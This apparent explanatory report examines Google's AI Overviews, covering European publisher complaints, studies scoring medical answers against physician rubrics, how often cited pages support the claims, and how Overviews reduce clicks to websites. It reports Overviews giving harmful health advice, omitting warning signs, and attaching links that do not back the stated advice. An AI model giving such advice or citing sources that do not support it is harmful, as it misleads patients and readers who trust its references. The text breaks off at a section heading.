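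Over the summer, the European Commission asked publishers whether they planned to use Google's new AI opt-out switch and what would persuade them to. Stanciuc (2026) argues in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* that the switch gives publishers little control if they can't afford to use it. At least half of the pages that Overviews cited in Xu and colleagues' study carried display advertising, so their owners depend on visits and have reason to fear both opting out and staying in.

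Five French publishing organisations added a complaint in late October, three months after Overviews arrived in France. They object that Google uses their articles, without "any transparency or effective control", in features that may replace visits to their sites. They haven't published the complaint or any traffic figures, so outsiders can't yet judge the evidence.

The Commission has already acted against Google Search under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest technology companies treat competitors. In July 2026, it fined the company €460 million and ordered changes to nine Google services. But the decision made no finding about AI Overviews, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*.

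## Health questions: accuracy, omissions and harmful advice

The normal range for a liver blood test depends on the patient. In January 2026, The Guardian reported that AI Overviews answered questions about it with "masses of numbers, little context" and did not account for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). Even if every number in such an answer is right for somebody, a person with liver disease could compare their result with the wrong range, decide they are healthy, and put off seeing a doctor.

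An answer like that could pass both a check for false statements and a check against its sources. To catch the problem, someone has to know what the answer should have contained. Medicine has unusually good evidence on this because physicians have listed what an answer should contain for thousands of questions.

### The Overviews that Google withdrew

The Guardian also found plain errors. Futurism's *Dangerous Advice* reports that one Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, the opposite of what doctors recommend. Others gave wrong information about cancer tests for women, which could lead someone to ignore real symptoms.

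Google disputed the findings, saying that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the Overviews linked to reputable sources, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*. It told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and often found the information "not inaccurate" and backed by good websites. The liver numbers may well be accurate, but the complaint was that the Overview left out what a patient needs to interpret them. Google conceded that Overviews sometimes miss context and said it makes broad improvements when they do.

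By January 11, Google had stopped showing Overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. Gizmodo tried both searches two days later and found short excerpts from ordinary results instead. Abbreviated versions such as "lft reference range" still returned an Overview at first. TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026) reported that, hours after The Guardian published its story on the removals, TechCrunch found no Overviews for the abbreviated versions either.

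Google removed Overviews for specific phrases but not for other health searches, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Eight months later, Google returned an Overview for 96.4% of the health questions that Agnoli and colleagues tried.

### Scoring an answer against a physician's list

Newspaper examples can show that bad answers exist, but not how common they are. Agnoli and colleagues at Northwestern University estimated the rate using HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI released for testing AI systems. Each conversation comes with a rubric, a list of physician-written criteria for grading the reply.

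The researchers kept 3,611 English-language health questions that a medical professional could answer. They dropped administrative tasks, such as writing up a patient's notes. Between September 16 and 18, 2026, they sent the questions to Google word for word, with the location set to the United States. They graded the 3,474 Overviews whose text they could capture.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, positive for something a good answer should include and negative for something it should avoid. An answer's score is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, including the negative ones, divided by the highest total it could have earned.

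Suppose someone asks whether to take antibiotics for a cold. In the rubric below, the first criterion comes from HealthBench and the others are invented:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections | +7 | 7 | 7 |
| Says how long a cold usually lasts | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| Lists symptoms that need a doctor, such as trouble breathing | +8 | 0 | 8 |
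| Suggests taking leftover antibiotics if the cold gets worse | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| **Score** | out of 20 | 7/20 = 35% | 12/20 = 60% |

Answer A contains nothing false and scores 35%. Answer B gives dangerous advice but scores 60% because it covers more of what the physician wanted. The score therefore doesn't show whether an answer is safe or correct, so Agnoli and colleagues counted harmful claims separately.

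### Most of the lost points were for omissions

On average, the Overviews scored 38.2% of the available points. They scored 54.2% on accuracy, which covers medically correct content and suitable caution where the evidence is uncertain. They scored 21.6% on completeness, which covers the key steps, caveats and warning signs a physician would expect.

The Overviews' average accuracy score was 54.2% mostly because they left things out. A rubric can award accuracy points for a correct fact, and an answer that never mentions the fact loses them. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that Overviews lost, or about 41 of the roughly 46 points lost by the average Overview. Stated errors accounted for the other 11%, or about five points.

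HealthBench also has a general criterion, applied to some conversations, that an answer should contain no factual errors. Of the 861 Overviews with this criterion, 93.4% met it, which is close to the 91% that Oumi found for short factual questions. The criterion doesn't cover omissions, so this figure alone could give too favorable an impression of Google's medical answers.

AI Overviews usually gave the typical advice about a symptom, but more often than not they left out what a physician would have added because of the patient's medication or history. They met 91% of the criteria that physicians had agreed on for use across many conversations, but only 43% of those written for a single question.

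Questions with only two or three criteria averaged 76.7% for accuracy and completeness combined, against 28.8% for those with four to seven criteria and 35.7% for those with eight or more. Agnoli and colleagues treat the number of criteria as a measure of complexity, but more than half of the criteria for the questions with the fewest criteria were the general kind that Overviews usually meet. The type of criterion, rather than the difficulty of the question, may therefore explain at least part of the drop.

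### Harmful claims and emergencies

For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid. One example was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The Overview contained at least one of the named claims for 22.2% of these questions.

That is about 458 answers, or 13% of all those graded. The 22.2% shouldn't be applied to health searches in general, because physicians presumably named a specific mistake where they thought one was likely. But 13% may underestimate the share of all graded answers with a dangerous mistake, since an Overview could also make one that no physician had anticipated.

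A general check for errors is a poor test of medical advice, and it missed many of these claims. Among Overviews that passed the "no factually incorrect information" criterion, 28% made a claim that a physician had specifically warned against. The same language model graded both criteria, so it found harmful claims in answers it had judged free of errors once a physician had told it what to look for. Some of the flagged advice may also be misleading without being strictly false.

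Overviews did much better at advising people when to seek care. On 413 of HealthBench's emergency-referral questions, 94.9% of the answers recommended care with appropriate urgency. About 21 did not, and Agnoli and colleagues don't report how many of those understated the urgency and how many overstated it. The difference matters because telling someone with chest pain to wait is far worse than sending a healthy person to a clinic.

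Results varied widely between types of question:

| Type of question | Accuracy and completeness score | Made a claim that physicians had named as inaccurate or harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency referrals | 62.0% | 13.0% |
| Medical evidence is uncertain | 47.1% | 27.5% |
| Answer should suit the person's expertise | 39.3% | 23.7% |
| Answer needs the right amount of detail | 36.3% | 35.4% |
| Health data tasks | 35.8% | 16.4% |
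| Question leaves out important information | 35.2% | 14.3% |
| Advice should fit local guidelines | 19.5% | 18.3% |

Each percentage in the last column is based on 55 to 625 answers, so the percentages for the smaller groups are imprecise. The score for local guidelines may be low partly because every search was made from the United States.

Agnoli and colleagues urge Google to turn off Overviews, or have them only refer people to a doctor, when a question is too complex or risky. But they classed both emergency referrals and questions about the right amount of detail as high risk, and emergency referrals had the lowest rate of harmful claims while questions about detail had the highest. Turning off Overviews for emergencies would remove the answers that did best against the physicians' criteria. The case for caution is stronger where a short, simplified answer can hide something important.

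### The pages behind the medical answers

For each question, Agnoli and colleagues also compared the pages the Overview cited with the top five ranked results, leaving out videos. A program scored every page it could read on six signs of trustworthiness, taken from two established checklists for health websites. The signs include a qualified author or reviewer, references, a visible date and a statement about funding or conflicts of interest.

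The ranked results scored higher on four of the six criteria, and the other two showed no clear difference. The gaps were small. The widest was for authority, where on average 64% of the ranked results and 59% of the cited pages had a credentialed author or came from a government body or academic institution. Overviews that cited any pages cited more than eight each, so they drew on a larger set than the five ranked results they were compared with.

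The choice of publishers shifted in the same direction. The Cleveland Clinic supplied 8.0% of the ranked results but 4.7% of the citations, and Britain's National Health Service supplied 3.1% of the results but 1.5% of the citations. WebMD, a commercial health site, had a larger share of the citations (2.0%) than of the results (1.4%). Overviews still cited official sources, and the websites of the US National Institutes of Health made up about 12% of both lists.

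None of the six signs measures whether a page is correct. Overviews whose sources scored higher on one checklist had slightly higher scores for accuracy and completeness, but those whose sources scored higher on the other checklist had slightly lower ones. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that commercial health sites and blogs often name their authors, whatever the quality of the advice.

### Whether the linked pages supported the advice

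A parent asked Google whether she should call a doctor after her child bumped their head. The Overview told her to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited for that advice contained it.

To measure how common this was, the researchers divided the Overviews into 24,060 statements, each a paragraph or bullet point with its own group of links. They could check about half. Of the full set, 20.8% were factual claims without a link, 17.8% were headings or conversational text, and 10.9% had no support in the pages the researchers could read but also linked to at least one page they could not.

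The researchers used HallOumi, Oumi's model for comparing a text with its sources, which classified 47.1% of the checkable statements as supported. The model was stricter than human coders. In a sample of 100 statements, it matched the coders' ratings for 76.1% of the statements they considered supported and 90.9% of those they considered unsupported.

Those two rates make it possible to estimate the true share. If a share *t* of the statements is really supported, HallOumi should approve 76.1% of them, plus 9.1% of the rest by mistake:

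0.761*t* + 0.091(1 − *t*) = 0.471

Solving this gives *t* = 0.567, so an estimated 56.7% of the checkable statements had support. Because the human check covered only 100 statements, the true figure could plausibly be between 45% and 69%.

Claims without links also limit what a reader can verify. If the 56.7% figure is right, links supported about 6,900 of the roughly 17,200 statements that were either checkable or had no link. By that count, a reader could verify a factual statement about health from its own links about 40% of the time.

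Overall, 9.4% of Overviews had no links. The rate was 17.6% for high-risk questions and 6.4% for low-risk ones, but much of that difference seems to come from very long questions. Among questions of 44 words or fewer, the rates were 7.5% and 4.3%.

### Why support did not predict accuracy

Agnoli and colleagues found no sign that Overviews give better medical advice when they follow their sources closely. The correlation between an Overview's support rate and its score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Overviews without links scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with links.

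The researchers offer three possible explanations, and more than one could be true:

- The web pages may be out of date or differ from the medical consensus, so following them closely doesn't help.
- Gemini may answer mostly from what it learned in training, in which case the retrieved pages contribute little.
- The links may not show what the model used, because the system writes an answer and then looks for pages that agree with it.

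The last of these partly fits Google's account of adding links after the text, although Google also says the model writes from search results.

Agnoli and colleagues propose putting the same questions to Gemini with and without search. If the scores were equal, the answers would be coming mostly from the model's memory. If search improved them, the retrieved pages would matter, and the lack of correlation would need another explanation, such as poor links. Distinguishing poor links from poor pages would also require comparing each answer with everything the model retrieved, including pages the reader never sees, which only Google can easily do.

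A simpler explanation, not among the three, is that support depends only on the statements an Overview makes, while the score, even for accuracy, depends mostly on what the Overview leaves out. An Overview that had three well-supported sentences but omitted warning signs would have perfect support and a poor score. Each answer's support rate is also imprecise, because it rests on about four checkable statements, and this random error can hide a real relationship. Among the shorter questions, the correlation was still negligible, at 0.06.

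The result is good evidence that a well-supported medical answer can be badly incomplete, but only weak evidence that links are irrelevant to whether the answer's statements are true.

### Why 57% here and 89% for trending searches

Xu and colleagues found that cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims in Overviews for trending searches. The subject of the questions can't explain the gap, because health was their best-supported topic, though in a small sample. The two teams measured different things:

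| | Trending searches | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
| What they counted | Single facts | Paragraphs or bullet points |
| Advice and instructions | Left out | Included |
| Pages they compared | Every readable page cited anywhere in the Overview | Only the pages linked to that paragraph or bullet |
| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi |
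| Supported | 89.0% | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |

The strictness of the classifier accounts for about ten points, which the correction already restores. Grok may also have been slightly too generous.

Harder questions probably explain some of the remaining 32 points. Before correction, support was 52.2% for the simplest medical questions and 46.3% for the most complex. Counting only short questions without follow-ups raised the rate from 47.1% to just 49.9%. Difficulty therefore made only a modest difference within the set, although even an easy medical question may be harder to answer from a web page than a question about when a game starts.

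The reported share of supported claims can depend heavily on the unit counted. Suppose a bullet point is one sentence with three facts, each with an 89% chance of being supported. If the chances are independent, all three will be supported only 70% of the time (0.89^3). Xu and colleagues, who count each fact separately, would report 89% for such sentences, while a method that requires the whole sentence to be supported would report 70%. Longer paragraphs raise the reported share instead, because Agnoli and colleagues counted a paragraph as supported if at least half of its factual sentences were.

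The choice of pages probably matters at least as much. If a page linked to the next bullet point contained the missing fact, Xu and colleagues would count the claim as supported and Agnoli and colleagues would not. HallOumi also checked each sentence against overlapping stretches of a page, each perhaps a thousand words long, and a single stretch had to support the whole sentence. A sentence that combined a dose from one page with a warning from another could fail even if both pages were right, and Overviews are designed to combine sources. Grok processed all the pages together.

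Nobody has yet run both methods on the same answers, though both teams have released their code and data. For now, the 89% figure is a better guide to whether a reader who checks every link could find a given fact, and the 57% figure is a better guide to whether the link beside a piece of medical advice supports it.

### How far the medical results apply

HealthBench questions are much longer than ordinary searches, with a median of 31 words, and one has 899. In 1,445 cases the person had sent a chatbot several messages, which Agnoli and colleagues joined into a single search that few people would ever type. To check whether this distorted the results, they separately analysed 1,714 single messages of 44 words or fewer. The score for accuracy and completeness was almost identical, at 39.6% against 39.3%. Even these messages are long for Google searches, so the study is a better guide to detailed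 questions than to a two-word search for a disease.

OpenAI designed HealthBench for chatbots, and some of its criteria don't suit Overviews well. A chatbot can ask a patient for more details before it answers, while an Overview has to respond to whatever the person typed. The rubrics are also meant for replies slightly longer than the Overviews' average of 283 words. Longer Overviews did score better, but the correlation was only 0.14, so brevity alone can't explain the low marks for completeness.

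GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, did all of the grading, checking the Overviews against 41,180 criteria. In a test on 3,000 responses that physicians had also graded, it agreed with them slightly more closely (0.707 on a scale up to 1) than they agreed with one another (0.681). But that test used only the general criteria, and 85% of the criteria in the study were specific to one conversation. The model may be less reliable on those, which include much of the medical detail.

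The most important gap is that Agnoli and colleagues did not grade the ranked results against the rubrics as a baseline. A person who read the top five pages might also miss most of what a physician would say. They report that Overviews were slightly more accurate than the language models OpenAI originally tested on HealthBench, which were about two years older, but less complete than the best of them. Neither comparison shows whether patients would be better off with links.

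### Baby care and pregnancy

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* used much more ordinary questions. The researchers took baby care and pregnancy queries from the ORCAS collection of real searches and reworded some of them, for a total of 1,508. They ran the searches from a New York address on April 8 and 9, 2025. An Overview was visible for 84% of them and a featured snippet for 32.5%.

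The two answers appeared together on 322 results pages. People compared them by hand and found them inconsistent in 32.3% of cases. The rate was 40.7% when they compared only the passages Google had highlighted, which might be all a hurried parent reads.

Only 1.8% of the pairs gave opposite answers, such as conflicting advice on whether feta cheese is safe in pregnancy, when a listeria infection can cause a miscarriage. Another 18.7% gave different numbers, and 11.8% differed in other ways, such as the conditions attached to the advice or how serious they made a risk sound. For questions beginning with "when", more than half of the pairs gave different numbers. Conflicting numbers might do harm if they are doses, but may not if they are estimates of how long baby acne lasts. The comparison can't show which answer in a pair was wrong, or whether the snippet or the Overview was wrong more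 often.

Of the Overviews, 96.6% were highly relevant to the question, but only 11% advised the reader to consult a health professional, as did 7% of the snippets. The researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for when such advice is necessary. A question about when babies start to smile hardly needs it, so the 11% is difficult to judge without knowing how many of the questions called for such advice. The figure doesn't conflict with the 94.9% for emergency referrals, because those questions were far more likely to need a doctor and Google's models had changed several times between the two measurements.

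The team also tested whether the wording of a question biases the answer, for example by asking whether juice is "safe" or "unsafe" for infants. Across 118 sets of questions, they found no statistically significant link between the tone of the question and the tone of the Overview. The result was close to the usual threshold for significance, so a small effect remains possible.

Google had also kept 157 Overviews hidden from readers. Of these, 16% had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. The hidden Overviews also disagreed with the featured snippet much more often, and many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. This suggests that at least some of Google's checks run after the model writes an answer, and that the answers they block are worse than the ones people see.

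### Harm that nobody records

None of these studies followed patients. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI guidance causes harm, no record of it exists outside the company's platform, and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. A doctor who sees a patient with advanced liver disease, for example, may never learn that an Overview persuaded the patient a year earlier that their blood test was normal.

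In November 2026, Liver UK and other British health charities, including Macmillan and Cancer Research UK, wrote an open letter to the government. They asked for safety standards for AI-generated health information and monitoring of its effects on patient safety (Liver UK, 2026).

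## Whether people click through to websites

A reader who sees an AI Overview can leave Google through a link in the Overview or through one of the ranked results below it. A site may have links in both places, and its owner will welcome a visitor from either. But readers who click a link in the Overview may be checking the answer or reading further, while those who click a ranked result may have skipped the Overview.

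Studies also count clicks in different ways. Suppose ten people each search once for a way to get rid of clover. One opens three pages, two open one page each, and seven open nothing. Three searches in ten led to a click, so 70% were zero-click searches, and there were 0.5 clicks per search. If each results page had 20 links, people clicked five of the 200 links, a click-through rate of 2.5% per link. These figures all describe the same ten searches, so a low rate in one study and a high rate in another may not conflict.

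### What Pew's panel did next

Chapekis and colleagues studied what people did immediately after a Google search, using March 2025 browsing records from 900 Pew panelists that included 91,121 visits to Google results pages. People clicked a search result on 8% of visits when the page had an AI Overview, compared with 15% when it had none. They clicked a source cited in the Overview on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with an Overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

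Chapekis and colleagues recorded only one next action for each visit, so the 8% of visits with a click on a search result and the 1% with a click on a link in the Overview don't overlap. Together they make 9%, so people were about 40% less likely to go to a linked page when there was an Overview. Reports that clicks fell by "nearly half" leave out clicks on the Overview's own links.

The comparison is observational because the researchers did not control who saw an Overview. Questions are more likely to return an Overview, and people who ask them may need only a one-sentence answer, with or without AI. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that accounted for each query's length and wording and each person's habits. The odds of clicking a result were still about half as high on pages with an Overview, though the gap was smaller for longer queries. The association between seeing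 an Overview and ending the session was much weaker for questions than for other searches. Such a model cannot fully adjust for what people wanted, because two people can type the same words for different reasons.

Because the researchers collected the results pages in April, they also had to assume that a query that returned an Overview in April had returned one in March. This must have put some queries in the wrong group. If those errors were random, they would have made the gap between the two groups look smaller than it was.

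Clicks were hard to identify too. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) counted a click only if the next page a person visited matched a link collected in April. If a result had dropped off the page by then, someone who had clicked it in March would appear to have left Google for an unrelated site. Around two-thirds of all searches were recorded as ending with the person either leaving for an unrelated site or staying on Google, so the study could have missed many clicks.

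The 1% figure for clicks on cited sources could be too low or too high, and is best read as "very few". The researchers collected only the first three links in each Overview, so they could not attribute clicks on later links to it. But when a page was linked in both the Overview and the ordinary results, they attributed any click on it to the Overview, even if the person had used the ordinary link.

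Google's complaint that the study's queries were unrepresentative matters less for click rates than for the trigger rate, because the same panel visited results pages with and without Overviews. The stronger objection is that the searches that produced Overviews already differed from those that didn't, and only an experiment can properly address that.

### An experiment that hid the Overviews

Agarwal and Sen ran a study in January and February 2026. They recruited Americans who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and checked the previous 20 days of browsing history to exclude people who mostly used their computers to fill in surveys. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening, 1,065 took part. The researchers also excluded 19 people who rated search results for Google, according to PPC Land.

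Each participant installed a browser extension, which assigned them to a group at random. For 396 people, Google looked the same as usual. For 374, the extension removed every AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure, and the two groups rated Google Search about equally well afterwards. The extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, but too many of them dropped out for a fair comparison.

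Because the assignment was random, the two main groups should, on average, have wanted the same things from Google, so any clear difference in their clicks should come from the Overviews.

In the paper's June 2026 revision, people made 0.37 outbound clicks per search when Google showed an Overview and 0.62 when the extension hid it. Zero-click searches made up 73% of searches with the Overview and 54% without it. Agarwal and Sen estimate that the Overview reduced outbound clicks by 39.8%. This is a net loss because they counted clicks to outside websites from anywhere on the page, including the Overview's own links.

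The researchers also had a built-in check, which they call a placebo group. Google returned no Overview for more than half of the searches, so on those the extension had nothing to hide and both groups saw the same kind of page. If the group without Overviews had clicked more on these searches too, something else would have been wrong, such as a group that happened to include keener readers. The April version of the paper, whose figures differ slightly from the revised ones, gives both comparisons:

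| | Overviews shown as usual | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Google returned an Overview** | | |
| Outbound clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| **Google returned no Overview** | | |
| Outbound clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |

The differences in the lower half are small enough to be chance.

The table also helps show how much of the gap in the Pew study Overviews could have caused. In the group that used Google as usual, 28% of searches with an Overview led to a click, against 50% of those without one. Pew made the same comparison, which can't separate the effect of Overviews from differences between the kinds of search. When the extension hid the Overviews, the 28% rose to 46%. So Overviews caused about 18 of the 22 percentage points, and the different kinds of search about four. If the same was true of Pew's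 panel, Overviews caused most of the gap that Chapekis and colleagues found.

Click rates were much lower in the Pew study than in the extension study. For searches with no Overview, Pew found a rate of 15%, compared with 50% in the extension study. Pew's matching method probably missed many clicks, whereas the extension recorded them directly. The ratio between Pew's rates with and without an Overview is therefore more reliable than either rate.

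### Which clicks disappear

Almost all of the loss came from Overviews at the top of the page, where more than 87% of them appeared. In the April figures, people made 0.32 clicks per search with an Overview at the top and 0.60 when the extension hid it. When the Overview was lower down, they made 0.68 clicks with it showing and 0.69 with it hidden. Moving every Overview down the page might not restore the clicks, because Google decides where each one goes and may put it lower when the searcher clearly wants a particular site.

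The first-ranked result lost the most clicks, falling by about half, from 0.23 per search without an Overview to 0.12 below one. Results further down lost fewer because they received few clicks even without an Overview.

In the revised paper, 71% of searches were informational, and hiding the Overview added 0.26 clicks to each on average. The researchers found no clear effect when people were looking for a particular site or trying to buy something, but they had fewer of those searches and could have missed a moderate effect.

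AI Overviews did not seem to reduce clicks on advertisements. People clicked about two ads per hundred searches that returned an Overview, whether or not they saw the Overview. With so few clicks, Agarwal and Sen could not have detected a small change.

Overviews seemed to reduce clicks more among older people and those comfortable with AI tools. Hiding an Overview added about 0.32 clicks per search for participants over 37 and 0.18 for the rest. The differences by age and by comfort with AI were both only just statistically significant, and the researchers tried five such comparisons, so another sample might not show them.

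Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the Overviews supplied about 8% of all clicks. That is about three clicks per hundred Overviews if "all clicks" means those on pages with an Overview, or about ten if it means every click people made from Google. Both are higher than the 1% reported by Pew, which missed the later links and counted at most one click per visit. Even ten would be far fewer than the roughly 25 clicks that each hundred Overviews take away.

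The experiment can't show why people clicked less. The Overview may have answered their question, or it may have pushed the first result down the screen. When the extension removed an Overview, it took away the answer and moved the links up at the same time. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to replace the Overview with content of the same height that doesn't answer the question.

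The participants were also all desktop users. An Overview can fill the screen on a phone, so the loss might be larger there, but nobody has run the same experiment on phones. The data also predate two changes Google made in 2026. In May it put links beside the text, which could bring websites more clicks, and in August it introduced full-length Overviews, which could bring them fewer.

### Why one loss has several percentages

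Agarwal and Sen found that clicks rose 88% when the extension hid Overviews at the top of the page. For every hundred searches with an Overview at the top, people make 32 clicks if they see it and 60 if it is hidden. Websites therefore lose 47% of their clicks on these searches when the Overview is shown. The 88% figure is higher because it expresses the same 28-click difference as a share of the 32 clicks people make when they see the Overview.

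Overviews reduce websites' total traffic from Google by about 16%, less than the 40% loss on searches that return an Overview, because most searches in the study returned none. About 41 of every hundred ordinary searches returned an Overview. Those 41 would lead to about 25 clicks without Overviews (41 × 0.62), and they lead to about 15 with them (41 × 0.37). The other 59 lead to about 38 clicks either way, so the total falls from about 64 to 54.

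Multiplying 41% by 40% gives the same answer only because searches that return an Overview would otherwise lead to about as many clicks per search as other searches. If they were mostly searches that nobody clicks on anyway, the overall loss would be smaller.

Across all searches in the April figures, people averaged 0.52 clicks per search with Overviews and 0.64 without, a loss of 19%. This estimate is higher because it includes the small difference on searches where the extension did nothing. Counting by person gives a lower loss of about 15%, since over two weeks people who saw Overviews made about 51 outbound clicks each and people who didn't made about 60. A reasonable estimate of the loss for these desktop users is therefore 15% to 19%, before allowing for sampling error.

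The overall loss of clicks rises with the share of searches that show an Overview. If 60% of searches showed one and each Overview still reduced clicks by 40%, the overall loss would be 24%. An individual site could lose much more or much less. A site that answers common questions about weeds may have an Overview above nearly all of its results, while a shop that people search for by name may lose few clicks.

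### Wikipedia

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates that Overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. The study compared English articles with the same articles in other languages, whose readers presumably didn't see Overviews when Google first released them in the United States.

Suppose daily visits to the English article on dandelions fell from 1,000 to 800, while visits to the version in another language fell from 1,000 to 950. The method would treat the 5% fall as the general trend and attribute the other 15 percentage points to Overviews.

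The method works only if nothing else affected English readers differently at the time, and Agarwal and Sen point out that it can't rule out other causes. If English speakers took up ChatGPT faster than others, for example, ChatGPT would account for some of the 15%. But English Wikipedia also has many readers outside the United States who had no Overviews at first, which would make the estimate too low.

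Both studies found an effect in the same direction, using methods with different weaknesses. The closeness of their figures is partly a coincidence, because the 15% is a share of visits to Wikipedia, the experiment's 16% is a share of clicks from Google to any website, and the studies cover different years.

### Industry figures

Marketing companies publish click data far more often than academics do, and from much larger samples, but it is hard to know what caused the numbers. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis by the research firm SparkToro, which found that as many as 68% of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to an outside website.

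Overviews account for only part of that. In the experiment's April figures, 60% of all searches ended without a click when people saw Overviews, and 50% did when the extension hid them. The experiment and SparkToro may not define a search without a click in exactly the same way. But if Overviews also add about ten percentage points to SparkToro's figure, well over half of American searches would end without a click even if Google switched Overviews off.

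Comparisons over time have a similar problem. The marketing agency Seer Interactive found that clicks on ordinary results fell 41% in a year for queries that returned no Overview, and UCLA Anderson Review describes the cause as unclear. Anyone comparing clicks before and after Overviews arrived could easily attribute that fall to Overviews.

### Google's billions of clicks

Google responds to studies like these by citing total clicks. Reid (2025), in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, wrote that Google continued to send "billions of clicks to the web every day". She called the volume "relatively stable" and said that reports of a decline relied on flawed methods. In July 2026, Nick Fox of Google said that the AI features alone were sending billions of clicks to websites every week.

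Search Engine Journal objected that neither figure came with a baseline, a denominator or a method. "Billions" could mean two billion or nine billion, and a number that was stable in 2025 may not be stable in 2026.

The totals and the experiment could still both be right. Total clicks are the number of searches multiplied by the clicks per search, so if Overviews remove 16% of clicks per search, 19% more searches would restore the total (1.19 × 0.84 ≈ 1). Agarwal and Sen found no sign that Overviews made people search more, though their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise of that size. Google could also gain searches for other reasons, such as having more users. If searches rose that much, websites would receive as many clicks as before, but fewer than the same searches would have brought them without Overviews.

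The weekly figure for AI features is plausible too. Google handles at least 5 trillion searches a year, or about 96 billion a week. If 41% of them returned an Overview, and people clicked a cited link three to ten times per hundred Overviews, they would make between 1 and 4 billion clicks a week, not counting AI Mode. This estimate is crude because it applies the behaviour of American desktop users to the whole world, but it shows that links people rarely use can still receive billions of clicks a week.

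### Click counts in Search Console

On December 1, 2026, Google began showing website owners worldwide how many clicks they get from its AI features. The figures are in Search Console, its free tool for site owners. The British competition order had required Google to give them to UK publishers by December 3, and some of those publishers had been waiting for the data before trying the new opt-out, according to *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

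*New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a new Search Console report that gives one click-through rate for AI Overviews and AI Mode combined, calculated as clicks divided by impressions. The report groups searches into topics instead of listing them, which Google says protects privacy.

The rates look very low partly because each linked site in an Overview counts as a separate impression. If a hundred people see an Overview with links to eight sites and four of them click one link each, that makes 800 impressions and four clicks, a rate of 0.5%. On this scale, the experiment's three to ten clicks per hundred Overviews would be about 0.4% to 1.3%, if Google counted all eight links as shown.

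Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, collected early figures from about ten sites. Together they had 165 million impressions and about 250,000 clicks, a click-through rate of 0.15%. But one site had 92.8% of the impressions and 68.5% of the clicks, and the combined rate for the others was about 0.66%. Individual rates ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%, and half of the sites were above 1%, so no single average describes them well.

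Google chose a more favourable comparison in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026), reporting that half of the sites that appear in its AI features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Schwartz's own site also had a higher rate in the AI features (0.7%) than overall (0.4%). *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) combined the figures for ten sites and found a lower rate in the AI features.

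Both can be right, because Google counted every site equally, while a combined rate mostly reflects the sites with the most impressions. "Search overall" is also an easy standard for some sites to beat, since it can include many appearances far down the results page, where hardly anyone clicks. The overall rate also appears to include AI features as well as ordinary search, since the data on those features come from the site's ordinary web search figures, according to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*.

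Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, checked a group of publishers' sites. AI features in Search brought the typical site a noticeable minority of its clicks, usually at a click-through rate below the site's overall average. Between the two periods he compared, AI impressions rose on every site, but the click-through rate fell on most of them. He also found that Google doesn't specify whether a click on Top Stories, a row of news headlines that can appear in an Overview, counts as a click from an AI feature. If it does, some news sites' AI click-through rates will be higher than the rates for their cited links alone.

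None of these figures measure how many clicks Overviews take away from websites. Search Console counts the people who clicked a link in an Overview, but it can't count those who would have clicked a ranked result if the Overview hadn't been there. A site could therefore have a high click-through rate in AI features and still get fewer visitors than before.

*Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out of the AI features to see how its traffic would change. The site estimated that the features had supplied 21% of its clicks from Google, and its ordinary listings may have gained some clicks after it opted out. A test like this can help a publisher decide whether to stay in, because it estimates how many clicks come from being cited. It doesn't measure how many clicks the site loses to Overviews, since they still appear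 above its ranked results after it opts out.

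## What a search without a click means

A search is zero-click if the user doesn't click a link, whether or not the answer helped. For example, three gardeners might ask Google whether they can sow grass seed in the same week as they spread a pre-emergent herbicide, and click nothing. One reads in the AI Overview that the herbicide would stop the grass from sprouting too, and puts the seed away. Another reads that the two are safe together, believes it and sows the seed. The third can't understand the text and gives up.

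Good abandonment means leaving a results page without clicking because the page itself met the need. Only the gardener who put the seed away is an example. A click count can't distinguish the three cases, yet people often take a missing click as a sign of contentment. For example, when Agarwal's business school summarized *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, a browser-extension experiment by Agarwal and Sen, it described users as "content with the answers on Google's own page".

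### Google's argument that little is lost

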